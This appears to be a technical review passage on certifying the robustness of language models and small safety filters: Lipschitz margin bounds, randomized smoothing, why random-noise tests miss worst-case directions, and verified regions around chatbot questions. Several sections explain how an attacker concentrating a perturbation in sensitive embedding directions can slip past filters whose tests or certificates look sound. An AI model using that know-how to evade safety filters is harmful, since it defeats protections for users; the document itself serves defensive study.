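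The median ratio of output change to step size was exactly zero, because most steps changed nothing. A few steps caused a jump, which raised the average to between about 260,000 and 8.8 million. These averages are large mainly because the steps are so small. If a step of 0.00000000001 moves the output by 0.0001, the ratio is ten million. The final hidden state never moved farther than about 0.015 from its starting point in these tests.

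Islam and colleagues describe three ranges of step size. The smallest steps leave the output unchanged, somewhat larger ones change it mainly through rounding, and in the third range the change depends mainly on the model's learned sensitivity. Comparing directions helps to distinguish the last two ranges. With Llama, they measured how far they could move the embedding in each of 4,096 directions before any digit of the final hidden state changed. The limit was around 10⁻¹⁰ in every direction and varied by only about a factor of three, even though the model's learned sensitivity ranged from 615 in the most sensitive direction to almost zero in the least. At a step of 0.1, the more sensitive directions did produce larger changes.

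Averaging also separates the two effects. A single measurement along the most sensitive direction gave a ratio above 900, higher than the learned sensitivity allows. Averaging 100 runs with slightly different noise brought the ratio close to 600, near the true value of 615.

Rounding can change the chosen token when the two leading candidates are almost tied. Islam and colleagues deliberately created such a near-tie and moved the embedding by at most 10⁻⁸ in each of two directions. The top-scoring token differed between neighbouring test points about 16% of the time. In their ordinary prompts, the gap between the two leading scores was much larger and hardly changed. Rounding is therefore mainly a reproducibility problem, because the same model may choose different tokens on two machines when the scores are nearly tied, and the rest of the text can then diverge. The boundaries that Janiak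 and colleagues found, however, emerge in training, so more precise arithmetic would not remove them.

### Irregular token embeddings

These experiments all concern the function that a model computes from its vectors, but the arrangement of the token embeddings may also be uneven. Many analyses assume that the embeddings lie on or near a manifold, a shape that looks like flat space of a fixed dimension when viewed closely enough. The surface of a ball is a two-dimensional manifold, for example, but two crossing sheets of paper are not, because they never look flat along the line where they cross.

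Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis*, tested the manifold assumption by counting how many tokens lie within a given distance of each token. If points are evenly spread, doubling the distance multiplies the count by four on a flat two-dimensional surface and by eight in three dimensions. The count grows as the distance raised to the power of the dimension, so plotting the logarithm of the count against the logarithm of the distance gives a straight line whose slope is the dimension. If the slope changes by more than chance can explain, they reject the manifold assumption near that token.

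A second, more lenient test allows the shape to have some thickness. In a cable, for example, the volume inside a small ball grows with the cube of the radius, but once the ball is wider than the cable, it grows only in proportion to the radius. On a log-log plot of volume against radius, the slope can therefore fall as the radius increases, but it shouldn't rise. GPT-2, Llemma 7B and Mistral 7B each had at least one token that failed this test too.

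| Model | Tokens that fail the manifold test | Typical dimension at short distances | Output tokens the theorem requires | Context window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 68 of 50,257 | 389 | 1,038 | 1,024 |
| Llemma 7B | 33 of 32,016 | 4,096 | 8,193 | 4,096 |
| Mistral 7B | 40 of 32,016 | 48 | 97 | 4,096 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 54 of 50,254 | 108 | 217 | 4,096 |

Only about one token in a thousand fails the test, but passing doesn't prove that a token's neighbourhood is smooth. The estimated dimension varies greatly within each vocabulary, which is further evidence against a single manifold. Many of the irregular tokens are word fragments or can appear only at the start of a word. Some have several meanings or grammatical roles, such as "affect" and "monitor", which can each be a noun or a verb.

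Robinson and colleagues prove that context can't smooth out these irregularities for every length of text, even though it usually settles which meaning of a word applies. If the space of all sequences of a given length is a manifold but the space of single tokens is not, then the space of sequences one token longer is not a manifold either.

A second theorem gives conditions under which the irregularities reach the output. Let w be the number of tokens in the context window, ℓ the number of entries in each embedding, and d the dimension of a smooth surface that contains all the token embeddings. Someone who collects m tokens of output needs

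m > 2wd/ℓ and m ≤ w.

For Mistral 7B, 2 × 4,096 × 48 / 4,096 is 96, so 97 output tokens are enough, and they easily fit in its window. Llemma 7B would need 8,193 tokens, which is twice its window. All four models meet the conditions if we use the lower dimensions estimated at longer distances. When the conditions are met, the outputs of a "generic" transformer preserve the shape of the input space, including its irregular points. "Generic" means that exceptions are rare in a mathematical sense, but a particular trained model could still be an exception.

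Robinson and colleagues infer that prompts with irregular tokens will get less stable responses, but they didn't measure this, and their theorem doesn't establish it. A smooth function can map a shape with a sharp corner to another shape with a sharp corner while sending nearby points to nearby points, so an irregularity can carry through to the output without making the output jump. A high proportion of irregular tokens would therefore be a reason to test a prompt more carefully, not evidence that the model will fail on it.

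### Why random noise can miss a dangerous direction

The plateau that Heimersheim and Mendel found is stability against random moves. It is much weaker evidence of stability against the worst move of the same length, because in a space with thousands of dimensions a random move is usually almost perpendicular to the worst one.

The hidden states in Llama-3.1-8B have 4,096 dimensions. If a random vector in that space has length 1, its squared components add up to 1, so they average 1/4,096 and a typical component has a size of about 1/64. Because the vector is equally likely to point in any direction, the same is true of its component along any fixed direction, including the one in which the model is most fragile. If a move of length 1 in that direction is just enough to change the output, a random move typically has to be about 64 times as long to get equally far in that direction.

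Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved a general version of this result for classifiers. In d dimensions, random noise typically has to be about √d times as long as the shortest move that changes the decision. They also considered an attacker who can search for the best move, but only among combinations of m random directions. The factor is then about √(d/m). In 4,096 dimensions, it falls quickly:

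| Random directions the attacker can combine | Length needed, compared with the worst-case move |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 64 times |
| 64 | about 8 times |
| 1,024 | about 2 times |
| 4,096 (all of them) | the same |

An attacker who controls 64 of the 4,096 dimensions, less than 2%, can close most of the gap between a random perturbation and a worst-case one. This result assumes that the decision boundary is nearly flat over the distances involved. Fawzi and colleagues confirmed the formula on image classifiers, but a language model's boundaries may curve too much for it to hold exactly.

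Repeating the noise test many times doesn't help much. Suppose again that the output changes after a move of length 1 in the fragile direction, and that a developer tests random moves of length 10. To cross a flat boundary, a random move would need a component of at least 1 in that direction, which is 6.4 times the typical size. The chance of this is less than one in ten billion per attempt, so a developer who tested a million noisy copies would almost certainly see no failure, even though a move one tenth as long in the fragile direction would cause one.

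GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions, and √768 is about 28. If the same formula applied to its 40° plateau, the model could tolerate a 40° rotation in a random direction and still fail after a rotation of less than 2° in the worst direction.

Islam and colleagues measured how unevenly a real model can respond to small moves in different directions. For the prompt "The capital of France is", a small move in Llama's most sensitive input direction changes the final hidden state at a rate of 615 units per unit moved. A random move has only 1/64 of its length in that direction, which contributes a rate of about 9.6. Other directions add to the total, but the 50th most sensitive has a rate of only 31. To find the worst case, a developer needs either a directed search, such as the optimised attacks that researchers use against safety training, or a mathematical bound on every direction at once, which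 is difficult to obtain for attention.

### How much of a random change has no effect?

Moving a model's vectors in some directions may have no effect on its output. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) examines this possibility for steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's hidden states to make its text more formal or polite, for instance. For small changes, the effect on the output is approximately Jv, where v is the added vector and J is a matrix of derivatives. The vectors for which Jv is zero form the null space of J. Under this approximation, adding any of them to a steering vector does not change the output, so many different vectors can produce the same behaviour.

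Venkatesh and Kurapath estimate that 86% of a random perturbation in Qwen2.5-3B, and 94% in Llama-3.1-8B, falls into the null space and leaves the output unchanged. If the estimates are right, they help explain why models tolerate so much random noise.

Venkatesh and Kurapath's result should be treated with caution because they didn't compute J. They counted the directions in which hidden states from 200 prompts varied noticeably, and found 57 to 63 out of 4,096 in Llama. But a direction in which hidden states rarely vary could still affect the output strongly if someone moved them along it. The sample is also too small to show how many directions matter. If each prompt contributes one hidden state, 200 prompts can vary in at most 199 directions, so at least 95% of Llama's dimensions would look empty however the model used them. The reported percentages also don't match the counts, since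 57 active directions out of 4,096 would leave 98.6% of the space empty, not 94%.

Their own measurements of the output also conflict with the idea that most of a random change is invisible. They added a random vector of the same length as the steering vector and at right angles to it. Classifier ratings of the generated text for traits such as formality changed little, but the scores from which the model calculates its next-token probabilities moved 54% to 105% as much as they had under the steering vector. A safety test that checks only one trait could therefore miss other changes in behaviour.

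*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* gives another reason for doubt. It compares changes to narrow groups of directions closely tied to the model's predictions with changes spread over nearly all the rest of the space. The spread-out changes affected the next-token probabilities 50 to 1,000 times as much. Each direction contributed little, but there were thousands of them. Small changes across the whole space could even have more effect than completely randomising a narrow group that matters for prediction.

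The 94% figure refers to squared length, so even if it is taken at face value, the visible part of the change would be √0.06, or about a quarter, of the vector's length. For Qwen, it would be more than a third.

A large null space would also make noise tests less informative about the worst case. Suppose only 57 of Llama's 4,096 dimensions affected the output. A random move of length 1 would shift the vector by only about 0.12 within those dimensions (√(57/4,096)). The developer would believe the test covered a radius of 1, but an attacker could put the full length of the move into those 57 dimensions.

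## How does smoothness become a guarantee?

Random tests can miss a dangerous direction, so a guarantee needs a bound that covers every direction. The simplest such bound limits how fast a model's scores can change as its input vector moves. If the scores change slowly and the top score is well above the others, a small move can't change the model's answer.

Brau and colleagues distinguish two ways of proving that a model's decision stays the same near an input. A verifier takes a model, an input and a radius, and either proves that the decision is the same throughout that radius or reaches no conclusion. A certification method takes only the model and the input, and returns a safe radius. Verification that always ends in a proof or a counterexample is NP-complete for ordinary networks, so no known method can handle every large network in a reasonable time. Certification avoids searching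 for counterexamples by using a sensitivity bound that the developer already has.

### The margin certificate

Let x be an input vector and F(x) the list of scores that a model gives to the possible answers. The model chooses the answer with the highest score. The Lipschitz constant L is the smallest number for which

‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

holds for every pair of inputs, where ‖ ‖ is Euclidean length. If L is 10, moving the input by 0.1 changes the list of scores by at most 1. The decision itself has no such constant, because it jumps from one answer to another at the boundary.

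Suppose the top score leads the second by a gap m. To overturn the decision, a change has to close that gap, and the shortest change that does so lowers the top score by m/2 and raises the second by m/2. Its length is √((m/2)² + (m/2)²), which equals m/√2. A move of length r changes the scores by at most Lr, so the decision is safe as long as Lr is smaller than m/√2:

r < m / (√2 · L).

Answers further down the list have a larger gap to close, so they need an even longer move.

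For example, if the scores are 5 and 3 and the Lipschitz constant is 10, the gap is 2 and the radius is 2/(1.414 × 10), or about 0.14. For the two scores to tie at 4, they must change by a combined length of 1.41, and a move shorter than 0.14 can't produce that change.

The guarantee depends only on the ratio of the gap to the Lipschitz constant, L. Dividing every score by 10 would lower L to 1 but also shrink the gap to 0.2. For the same reason, a large gap guarantees nothing if L is unknown. Brau and colleagues compare two classifiers on one photograph from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images. An ordinary network had a gap of 10.2, but changing the image by a distance of about 0.07 was enough to erase it. A network built to have a Lipschitz constant of 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24.

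### How layer constants multiply

A network applies its layers in sequence, so multiplying their constants gives a bound for the whole network. If one layer stretches distances by up to 3 and the next by up to 2, the pair stretches them by at most 6. The constant of a weight matrix is its largest singular value, which is the most it can stretch any vector. Most activation functions, the simple non-linear steps between matrices, have a constant of 1 or less. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) gives constants of 1/4 for the sigmoid function and 1/2 for softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, correcting some earlier papers that used 1 for both. Using 1 makes the bound too large by a factor of 4 at every sigmoid layer and 2 at every softmax layer.

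Even when the constant for each layer is exact, the product can be far higher than the network's true constant, because different layers may stretch different directions. For example, one layer might double horizontal distances and halve vertical ones, and the next might do the reverse. Each has a constant of 2, so the product is 4, but together they leave every vector unchanged, so the true constant is 1. After ten such pairs, the product is over a million, and the true constant is still 1. With a gap of 2, the true safe radius would be 1.41, but the certificate would give about 0.000001.

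Calculating the exact Lipschitz constant of a whole network is NP-hard, so developers who want useful certificates usually design the network so that the product of its layers' constants is an accurate estimate. They use orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect vectors without changing their length. They also have to train for a large gap between the top two scores, because a network with a constant of 1 that was trained only for accuracy gives valid certificates with a radius close to zero.

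Transformers are harder to bound because each block adds its update to the vector already in the residual stream, and when two functions are added, their constants add too. Passing the vector through unchanged has a constant of 1, so a block whose update also has a constant of 1 gives a total of 2. In an 80-layer model with two such blocks per layer, the product would be 2¹⁶⁰, or about 10⁴⁸.

### Why attention has no global constant

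*The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2021) proved that standard self-attention, which compares tokens by taking dot products of their vectors, has no Lipschitz constant when its inputs are unbounded.

An example with three tokens, 0, s and −s, shows why. Each token is a single number instead of a vector. Attention replaces the first token, x₁, with a weighted average of all three, where the weight of each token xⱼ is proportional to e^(x₁xⱼ). The weights are equal when x₁ is 0. If x₁ rises slightly, weight shifts from −s to s, and the average moves more when those two tokens are farther apart. Kim and colleagues' formula gives the average's rate of change at x₁ = 0 as the variance of the three numbers plus one third, or 2s²/3 + 1/3. The rate is 1 when s is 1, 67 when s is 10 and 6,667 when s is 100, so no constant bounds it for every value of s.

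They also propose a replacement that weights tokens by the squared distance between them. It does have a Lipschitz constant, provided the block uses the same matrix for queries and keys. But developers would have to train models with it from the start, and the bound on the constant still grows with the length of the text.

In a working transformer, s can't grow without limit, because normalisation layers rescale each token's vector before it enters the attention block. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2024), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, therefore studied inputs of limited length. For n tokens whose vectors are no longer than R, they proved that the constant of one attention head is at most

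√3 · ‖V‖ · √(‖A‖²R⁴(4n + 1) + n),

where ‖V‖ and ‖A‖ are the largest singular values of two matrices that the model learns. For a given model, this grows roughly with the square root of n. A similar bound holds for masked attention, the kind in which each token can draw only on earlier ones.

The square root comes from measuring the change across the whole text. Suppose every token attends almost entirely to the same token, and that token moves by a distance δ. Each of the n outputs then moves by about δ, so the combined change has length of about √(nδ²) = √n · δ.

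Castin and colleagues built inputs for BERT and a randomly initialised GPT-2 on which sensitivity grew at the worst-case rate of √n. On passages from *Alice in Wonderland* and news stories, it grew more slowly, at about the fourth root of n. At that rate, a text 16 times as long would be twice as sensitive, compared with four times as sensitive in the worst case. These passages had at most 100 tokens, far fewer than current models routinely process. In the trained GPT-2, however, sensitivity could grow faster than √n, apparently because longer passages produced token vectors with larger magnitudes.

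A certificate needs a bound on the normalisation layers as well as on attention. Brau and colleagues note that the sensitivity of the usual kind of normalisation layer grows without limit as the entries of a token's vector become nearly equal.

The last step of a language model, which calculates next-word probabilities from the final hidden state, is much easier to bound. *Semantic Smoothing for Language Models via Distribution Estimation and Embeddings* (Balasundaram, Narashiman and colleagues, 2026) shows that if two final hidden states are a distance D apart, the KL divergence between their next-word probabilities is at most 2LD, where L is the length of the longest word vector used in the calculation. With L equal to 1 and D equal to 0.05, the divergence can't exceed 0.1. This bound applies only to distances between final hidden states, so a developer who wants a guarantee about the input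 embeddings also needs a bound on all the earlier layers.

### What a small bound costs a language model

Newhouse, Hess and colleagues trained transformers with a bounded Lipschitz constant in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025). They limited the size of every weight matrix after each training step and removed layer normalisation. They also replaced the usual residual addition with a weighted average of the old vector and the block's output, which stops the constant from doubling at each block as long as the vectors stay small. To calculate the bound, they worked out how large the vectors could become at each layer, then used those limits to bound each attention block and combined the results.

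A tiny transformer trained on Shakespeare with a bound below 2 reached 60% accuracy and a lower loss than a published baseline, although the researchers caution that the baseline may have been poorly tuned. They then trained models with 145 million parameters on internet text.

| Model | Lipschitz bound | Next-token accuracy | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard baseline | none | 39.4% | 148,480 |
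| Tightest limit on weights | 10 | 21.2% | 14 |
| Looser limit | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% | 292 |
| Loosest limit | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% | 160 |

The model with a bound of 10 predicted the next token correctly about half as often as the baseline. Matching the baseline raised the bound to 10²⁶⁴ and took four times as much training text. Newhouse and colleagues measure vectors by their root-mean-square size, not their Euclidean length, so their bounds must be converted before they go into the margin formula, but at 10²⁶⁴ the conversion hardly matters. A gap of 2 would give a radius with more than 250 zeros after the decimal point. Islam and colleagues found that rounding in Llama-3.1-8B already erases moves smaller than about 10⁻¹⁰, so the certificate would cover only the original vector.

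### Why a loose bound does not prove fragility

The figure of 10²⁶⁴ is an upper limit on how much this model can amplify a small change. The true maximum may be much lower, because the calculation assumes that every layer amplifies the change as much as possible in the same direction, with vectors as large as the weights permit. Over a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest activation (a single entry in one of the model's internal vectors) was 160, compared with 148,480 in the baseline. Newhouse and colleagues infer from this that the model operates far from the worst case and that their bound may be loose. Small activations don't prove that the model is insensitive, but they show that the conditions assumed in the calculation did not occur on that text.

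Measurements give a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant. If someone finds a move of length 0.01 that changes the scores by 6, the constant must be at least 600. Proving fragility requires finding a move like this, and proving safety requires an upper bound, so neither is settled when the two bounds are hundreds of orders of magnitude apart.

Some evidence suggests that models trained to have a smaller bound are also more robust in practice. Newhouse and colleagues compared two small image classifiers that were both about 45% accurate on CIFAR-10, one with a bound of 15.2 and the other with a bound of 7,618.8. The first lost accuracy more slowly under attack. They didn't run the same comparison on their language models.

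### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing turns any classifier, including a transformer, into a function with a known Lipschitz constant. The method makes many copies of an input vector, adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every entry of each copy, and runs the original classifier on all of them. The smoothed classifier returns the most common answer. Researchers were already using the technique when *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved the exact radius, in Euclidean distance, within which that answer is guaranteed not to change.

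Suppose a filter answers either "allow" or "block", and let p be the probability that it blocks a noisy copy of a request. The smoothed filter blocks the request if p is above one half. The certificate has to establish how far the request's vector can move before p drops to one half.

For a given p, the fastest possible drop occurs when the filter's boundary is flat and the vector moves straight towards it. Let t be the distance to that boundary. The filter blocks a copy whenever the noise in the direction of the boundary is less than t, which happens with probability

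p = Φ(t/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Solving for the distance gives t = σΦ⁻¹(p). After a move of length r towards the boundary, the probability is Φ((t − r)/σ), which stays above one half as long as r is less than t. The certified radius is therefore

r = σΦ⁻¹(p).

Any other boundary with the same p would make the probability fall more slowly, so the radius is safe for every classifier. With σ = 0.25, it depends on p as follows:

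| Probability p of the winning answer | Φ⁻¹(p) | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| 0.90 | 1.28 | 0.32 |
| 0.99 | 2.33 | 0.58 |
| 0.999 | 3.09 | 0.77 |

With more than two answers, the radius is σ/2 times the difference between Φ⁻¹ of the top answer's probability and Φ⁻¹ of the second's. Brau and colleagues show that this is another margin certificate. For any original classifier, Φ⁻¹(p) has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ, or 4 when σ is 0.25.

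The guarantee covers the majority vote, not the original classifier. A filter could wrongly allow a tiny pocket of vectors, and a request inside that pocket would get through if the developer ran the filter once without noise. The vote would still block the request, because nearly all of its noisy copies would fall outside the pocket.

### What random samples can prove

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling. The developer counts how many copies get the winning answer, calculates a lower limit for p at a chosen confidence level, such as 99.9%, and puts that limit into the formula. The certificate then holds with the same confidence.

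Even a unanimous vote doesn't prove that p is 1. If all n copies agree, the lower limit at 99.9% confidence is 0.001^(1/n). With σ = 0.25, the largest radius that a developer can certify is then:

| Copies, all in agreement | Lower limit for p | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 0.80 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 0.95 |

Each tenfold increase in computation adds less to the radius than the one before. With 10,000 noisy copies of the input, a large language model must run 10,000 times to certify one yes-or-no decision. A free-form reply is harder to certify, because the noisy runs may all produce different text, leaving no majority answer.

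In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) criticise smoothing because it takes a lot of computation and its certificates can be wrong. Most studies certify at most 1,000 test images because each one takes thousands or tens of thousands of model runs. Studies usually keep the rate of false certificates below 0.1%, but Hu and colleagues consider even that too high where security depends on the result. At that rate, a service that issued a million certificates could have overestimated p for up to about 1,000 of them.

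Sampling can also make certificates too conservative. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* applied the method to a classifier built on a language model, using σ = 0.25 and 200 samples for certification.

In every comparison in this 2026 study, the smoothed classifier withstood attacks more often than its certificates guaranteed, by up to 30 percentage points. The study attributes the gap to the small number of samples. The attacks may also have been weak, since they were designed against a different, simpler model and then transferred, and this could explain part of the gap.

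*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reduces the computation needed by calculating how noise spreads through a linear approximation of the network around the input. It reports certification nearly ten times as fast as ordinary sampling, and much higher certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10, that accuracy falls only from 86.1% to 81.0% as the radius grows sixfold, while the best earlier method in the comparison falls from 69.8% to 29.2%. These results depend on how closely the approximation matches the real network, which is a weaker basis than samples from the network itself.

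### Noise in thousands of dimensions

Smoothing is consistent with the earlier example, in which a million random moves of length 10 would almost certainly miss a failure at distance 1. Gaussian noise of that length in 4,096 dimensions has a σ of about 10/64, or 0.16. If all million copies agree, the theorem certifies a radius of about 0.68 at 99.9% confidence. A failure at distance 1 lies outside that radius, so it would be a mistake to treat the length of the noise, 10, as the safe radius.

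The example also shows that a classifier must tolerate noise much larger than the radius being certified. With σ = 0.25 and 4,096 dimensions, the noise typically has a length of 0.25 × √4,096 = 16. To certify a radius of 0.58, the classifier must give the same answer on 99% of noisy copies, which typically lie about 28 times that far from the original input.

Longer texts make the ratio worse. If a prompt has 100 tokens with 4,096 numbers each, the total noise has a length of about 160, but p = 0.99 still gives a radius of 0.58 for the whole prompt. An attacker who spread that distance evenly across the tokens could move each one by only 0.058 before leaving the certified region.

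Adding more noise doesn't always enlarge the radius. Cohen and colleagues say that σ controls a trade-off between robustness and accuracy, because noise that is too strong hides the information the classifier needs. If raising σ from 0.25 to 0.5 lowers p from 0.9 to 0.7, the radius shrinks from 0.32 to 0.26.

### Certified accuracy in 2026

Researchers usually report certified robust accuracy, which is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly and can certify at a given radius. The best-developed results are for images. LipNeXt, introduced by Hu and colleagues in January 2026, is a network with up to two billion parameters and a Lipschitz constant of 1. It contains no attention and instead mixes information across an image by shifting some of the numbers at each position to neighbouring positions, which leaves the overall length of the data unchanged. It combines these shifts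 with orthogonal matrices.

| Test set and model size | Accuracy without certificate | Radius | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 512 million parameters | 92.7% | 0.14 | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 512 million parameters | 92.7% | 0.42 | 55.8% |
| ImageNet, 2 billion parameters | 57.0% | 0.14 | 41.2% |
| ImageNet, 2 billion parameters, trained for a larger radius | 41.0% | 1 | 22.4% |

ImageNet is a larger and harder set of photographs in 1,000 categories. The best earlier network of this kind in Hu and colleagues' comparison certified 14.2% at radius 1, so the improvement is substantial, and accuracy was still rising with model size. But the radii are small. A radius of 0.14 is equivalent to changing one colour value of one pixel by 36 of its 255 brightness steps, or changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by less than one step.

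Smoothed classifiers can certify larger radii, but their guarantees are statistical. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues had already certified 49% accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5, compared with LipNeXt's 41.2% at 0.14.

Language models are much further behind. Brau and colleagues write in their October 2026 tutorial that they know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, the older image architecture. Researchers have begun to certify text classifiers against a given number of edits instead of a distance between vectors, but that requires a different measure of sensitivity.

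The software that calculates a certificate can also be wrong. Brau and colleagues describe a formal check that found exploitable flaws in one published certification program. In one demonstration, the program certified 98.42% of a set of handwritten digits at a radius of 1.58, even though adversarial examples existed within that distance. A common method for estimating a matrix's largest singular value can also inflate the radius, because it approaches the true value from below. If a developer stops it too early and uses 8 for a Lipschitz constant that is really 10, a gap of 2 appears to give a radius of 0.18 instead of 0.14.

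A valid certificate proves that a decision is stable, but the decision may still be wrong. Researchers can exclude wrong answers from certified robust accuracy because they have the true labels for the test images, but a deployed model's inputs have no such labels. The LipNeXt model trained for radius 1 misclassifies 59% of ImageNet images, and the margin formula gives a safe radius for those answers too.

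## Does a certified region contain the sentences that matter?

A certificate covers every vector in a region, but most vectors don't correspond to any sentence a user could send. This problem hardly arises for images, because almost any small change to the pixel values gives another valid image. Casadio and colleagues study the *embedding gap*, the mismatch between a region of vectors and the sentences it is supposed to represent.

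The gap can spoil a certificate in two ways. The region may contain no sentence except the one at its centre, so the proof covers no rewordings. Or it may contain sentences with a different meaning, for which the guaranteed answer is wrong. Developers can't check by listing the sentences in a region, because most encoders can't turn an embedding back into a sentence.

### Two small filters

Casadio and colleagues measured the gap on two filters that could screen questions to a chatbot. The first recognises when users ask whether they are talking to a machine, a question that proposed laws would require chatbots to answer truthfully. Of the 6,800 questions in its dataset, R-U-A-Robot, 2,720 clearly ask about the chatbot's identity, 680 are ambiguous and 3,400 ask something else. The researchers grouped the ambiguous questions with the clear ones, since an unnecessary disclosure does little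 harm. The second filter recognises medical questions, so the chatbot can decline to give advice. Its dataset has 1,417 medical questions and 1,500 others.

Each filter is a two-layer classifier that takes a sentence vector of 30 numbers, derived from a small Sentence-BERT encoder. The two filters were 93.6% and 94.5% accurate on test questions. Existing tools can verify the filters because they are tiny by current standards. The proofs cover only the classifier and take the encoder's output as given.

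The study scores a set of regions on two measures. *Verifiability* is the percentage of regions in which a verifier can prove that the classifier gives the intended answer at every point. *Generalisability* is the percentage of new sentences whose vectors fall inside at least one region. If V is the set of new vectors and S₁ to Sₗ are the regions, it equals

|V ∩ (S₁ ∪ … ∪ Sₗ)| / |V|.

Software generated the new sentences from the original questions, mostly by adding typos ("Are you a robt?") or by repeating, deleting or reordering words. These sentences are much closer to the originals than most paraphrases, so the test is fairly easy.

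### Small cubes are nearly empty

The simplest regions were cubes, one around each question that the filter should catch. Each cube contained every vector whose 30 entries each differed from the question's by at most a fixed amount, the half-width. The researchers then ran a verifier called ERAN.

| Half-width | Robot cubes verified | New robot questions inside | Medical cubes verified | New medical questions inside |
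|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 88.67% | 1.95% | 97.86% | 0.09% |
| 0.05 | 0.00% | 38.47% | 5.00% | 28.49% |

The small cubes score highly on verifiability, but that measure doesn't show how few sentences they contain. In the medical data, they contain just 10 of 11,209 new sentences, so a single typo is usually enough to leave the certified region. The larger cubes contain many more sentences, but ERAN can verify almost none of them.

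A region's volume poorly predicts how many sentences it contains. Making a cube ten times as wide in 30 dimensions multiplies its volume by 10³⁰, yet the larger robot cubes held only about 20 times as many new questions as the small ones. The researchers also drew a single box around all the robot questions and trimmed it to exclude the other class. This box had more than 10¹⁹ times the volume of one of the larger cubes but held only 50.91% of the new questions, and ERAN could not verify it.

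ERAN relies on loose bounds, so its results understate how many cubes are safe. Marabou is slower but can settle each case exactly for networks this small. It verified 1.79% of the larger robot cubes and 37.96% of the larger medical ones.

Even an exact verifier can be too strict for text. A cube fails if it contains a single misclassified vector, even if no sentence a user could type produces that vector. Such a vector still matters if an attacker can change the embeddings directly.

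### Regions built around rewordings

Casadio and colleagues address this problem by using actual variants of a sentence to shape its region, which they call a *semantic subspace*. For "Can u tell me if you are a chatbot?", they generated six variants by editing words, encoded all seven sentences, and took the smallest box containing the seven vectors. In each dimension, the box runs from the lowest of the seven values to the highest.

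A box can still include corners that are far from every variant. In the invented plane, "delete the file" is at (4, 3) and "remove the file" is at (3, 4). The smallest unrotated box around them runs from 3 to 4 in both directions, so it has a corner at (4, 4), where "do not delete the file" lies. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees shrinks the box to the line between the two commands, which leaves the negation out. The researchers rotated all their boxes in a similar way, to match the directions in which the vectors varied most. The tightest convex shape around the vectors would fit even better, but the computation needed to construct it grows as p^(m/2) for p points in m dimensions, which is about five trillion for seven points in 30 dimensions.

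They also trained the classifiers on these regions. At each step, the training procedure searched a region for the vector the classifier handled worst, then adjusted the classifier to classify that vector correctly. The table gives Marabou's results before and after this training, with each classifier trained on the same kind of region it was tested on.

| Region | Verified before training | Verified after training | New sentences inside |
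|---|---|---|---|
| Robot, cubes of half-width 0.05 | 1.79% | 18.46% | 38.47% |
| Robot, boxes around word edits | 11.69% | 45.12% | 47.67% |
| Medical, cubes of half-width 0.05 | 37.96% | 62.57% | 28.49% |
| Medical, boxes around rephrasings | 61.57% | 82.24% | 28.74% |

The boxes did better than the cubes on both measures, although they covered barely more medical sentences. The robot boxes had about the same average volume as the cubes, so their advantage comes from shape and position. The test may partly explain their better coverage, since the new robot questions include the same kinds of word edits that the researchers used to build the boxes.

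Searching for the worst vector was essential. When the researchers instead added the variants to the training data as ordinary examples, Marabou verified 11.30% of the robot boxes and 38.22% of the medical ones, which is worse than with no extra training. The shape of the training region mattered more for the medical boxes than for the robot boxes. With a classifier trained on cubes, Marabou verified 41.93% of the robot boxes, close to the 45.12% for a classifier trained on the boxes themselves, but only 66.22% of the medical boxes, compared with 82.24%.

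Generalisability counts the sentences in all regions, including regions that the verifier rejected. If the verified boxes contain an average share of the new sentences, the proofs cover about 22% of the robot questions (45.12% of 47.67%) and 24% of the medical ones, though overlap between boxes could raise these figures. This coverage is much higher than that of the small cubes, whose proofs cover less than 2%, but most near-copies still have no guarantee.

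The training also made the filters raise more false alarms. In a later experiment, the researchers added rephrasings by Vicuna, a 2023 chatbot, to the variants. On edited and rephrased test questions, the trained robot filter caught 94.7% of the questions about identity, up from 71.9%. But the share of its alarms that were correct fell from 94.8% to 81.3%. With a larger encoder, this share fell from 95.5% to 58.5%, compared with about 50% if the filter flagged every question.

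### When the wrong sentence is inside

To measure the second problem, Casadio and colleagues define *embedding error* as the percentage of regions that contain at least one known sentence from another class. Each such region counts once, however many of these sentences it contains. A score of zero means that no region contained a tested sentence from another class, but untested ones could still fall inside.

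The harm from an embedding error depends on what the region is meant to contain. If it is meant to contain questions that require disclosure, an error makes the chatbot announce that it is a machine when nobody asked. If it is meant to contain requests that are safe to answer, an error can certify a dangerous request as safe, so the researchers verified only the class that their filters were supposed to catch.

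Errors can come from the encoder, which may place sentences with different meanings close together, as it often does with negation. They can also come from the variants used to build the region. Two people rated 290 pairs of original and altered sentences, partly on whether the altered sentence still belonged to the original's class.

| Alteration | Class changed, first rater | Class changed, second rater |
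|---|---|---|
| Robot questions, typos and word edits | 0.9% | 4.5% |
| Robot questions, Vicuna rephrasings | 20% | 24% |
| Medical questions, typos and word edits | 0% | 0% |
| Medical questions, Vicuna rephrasings | 4% | 0% |

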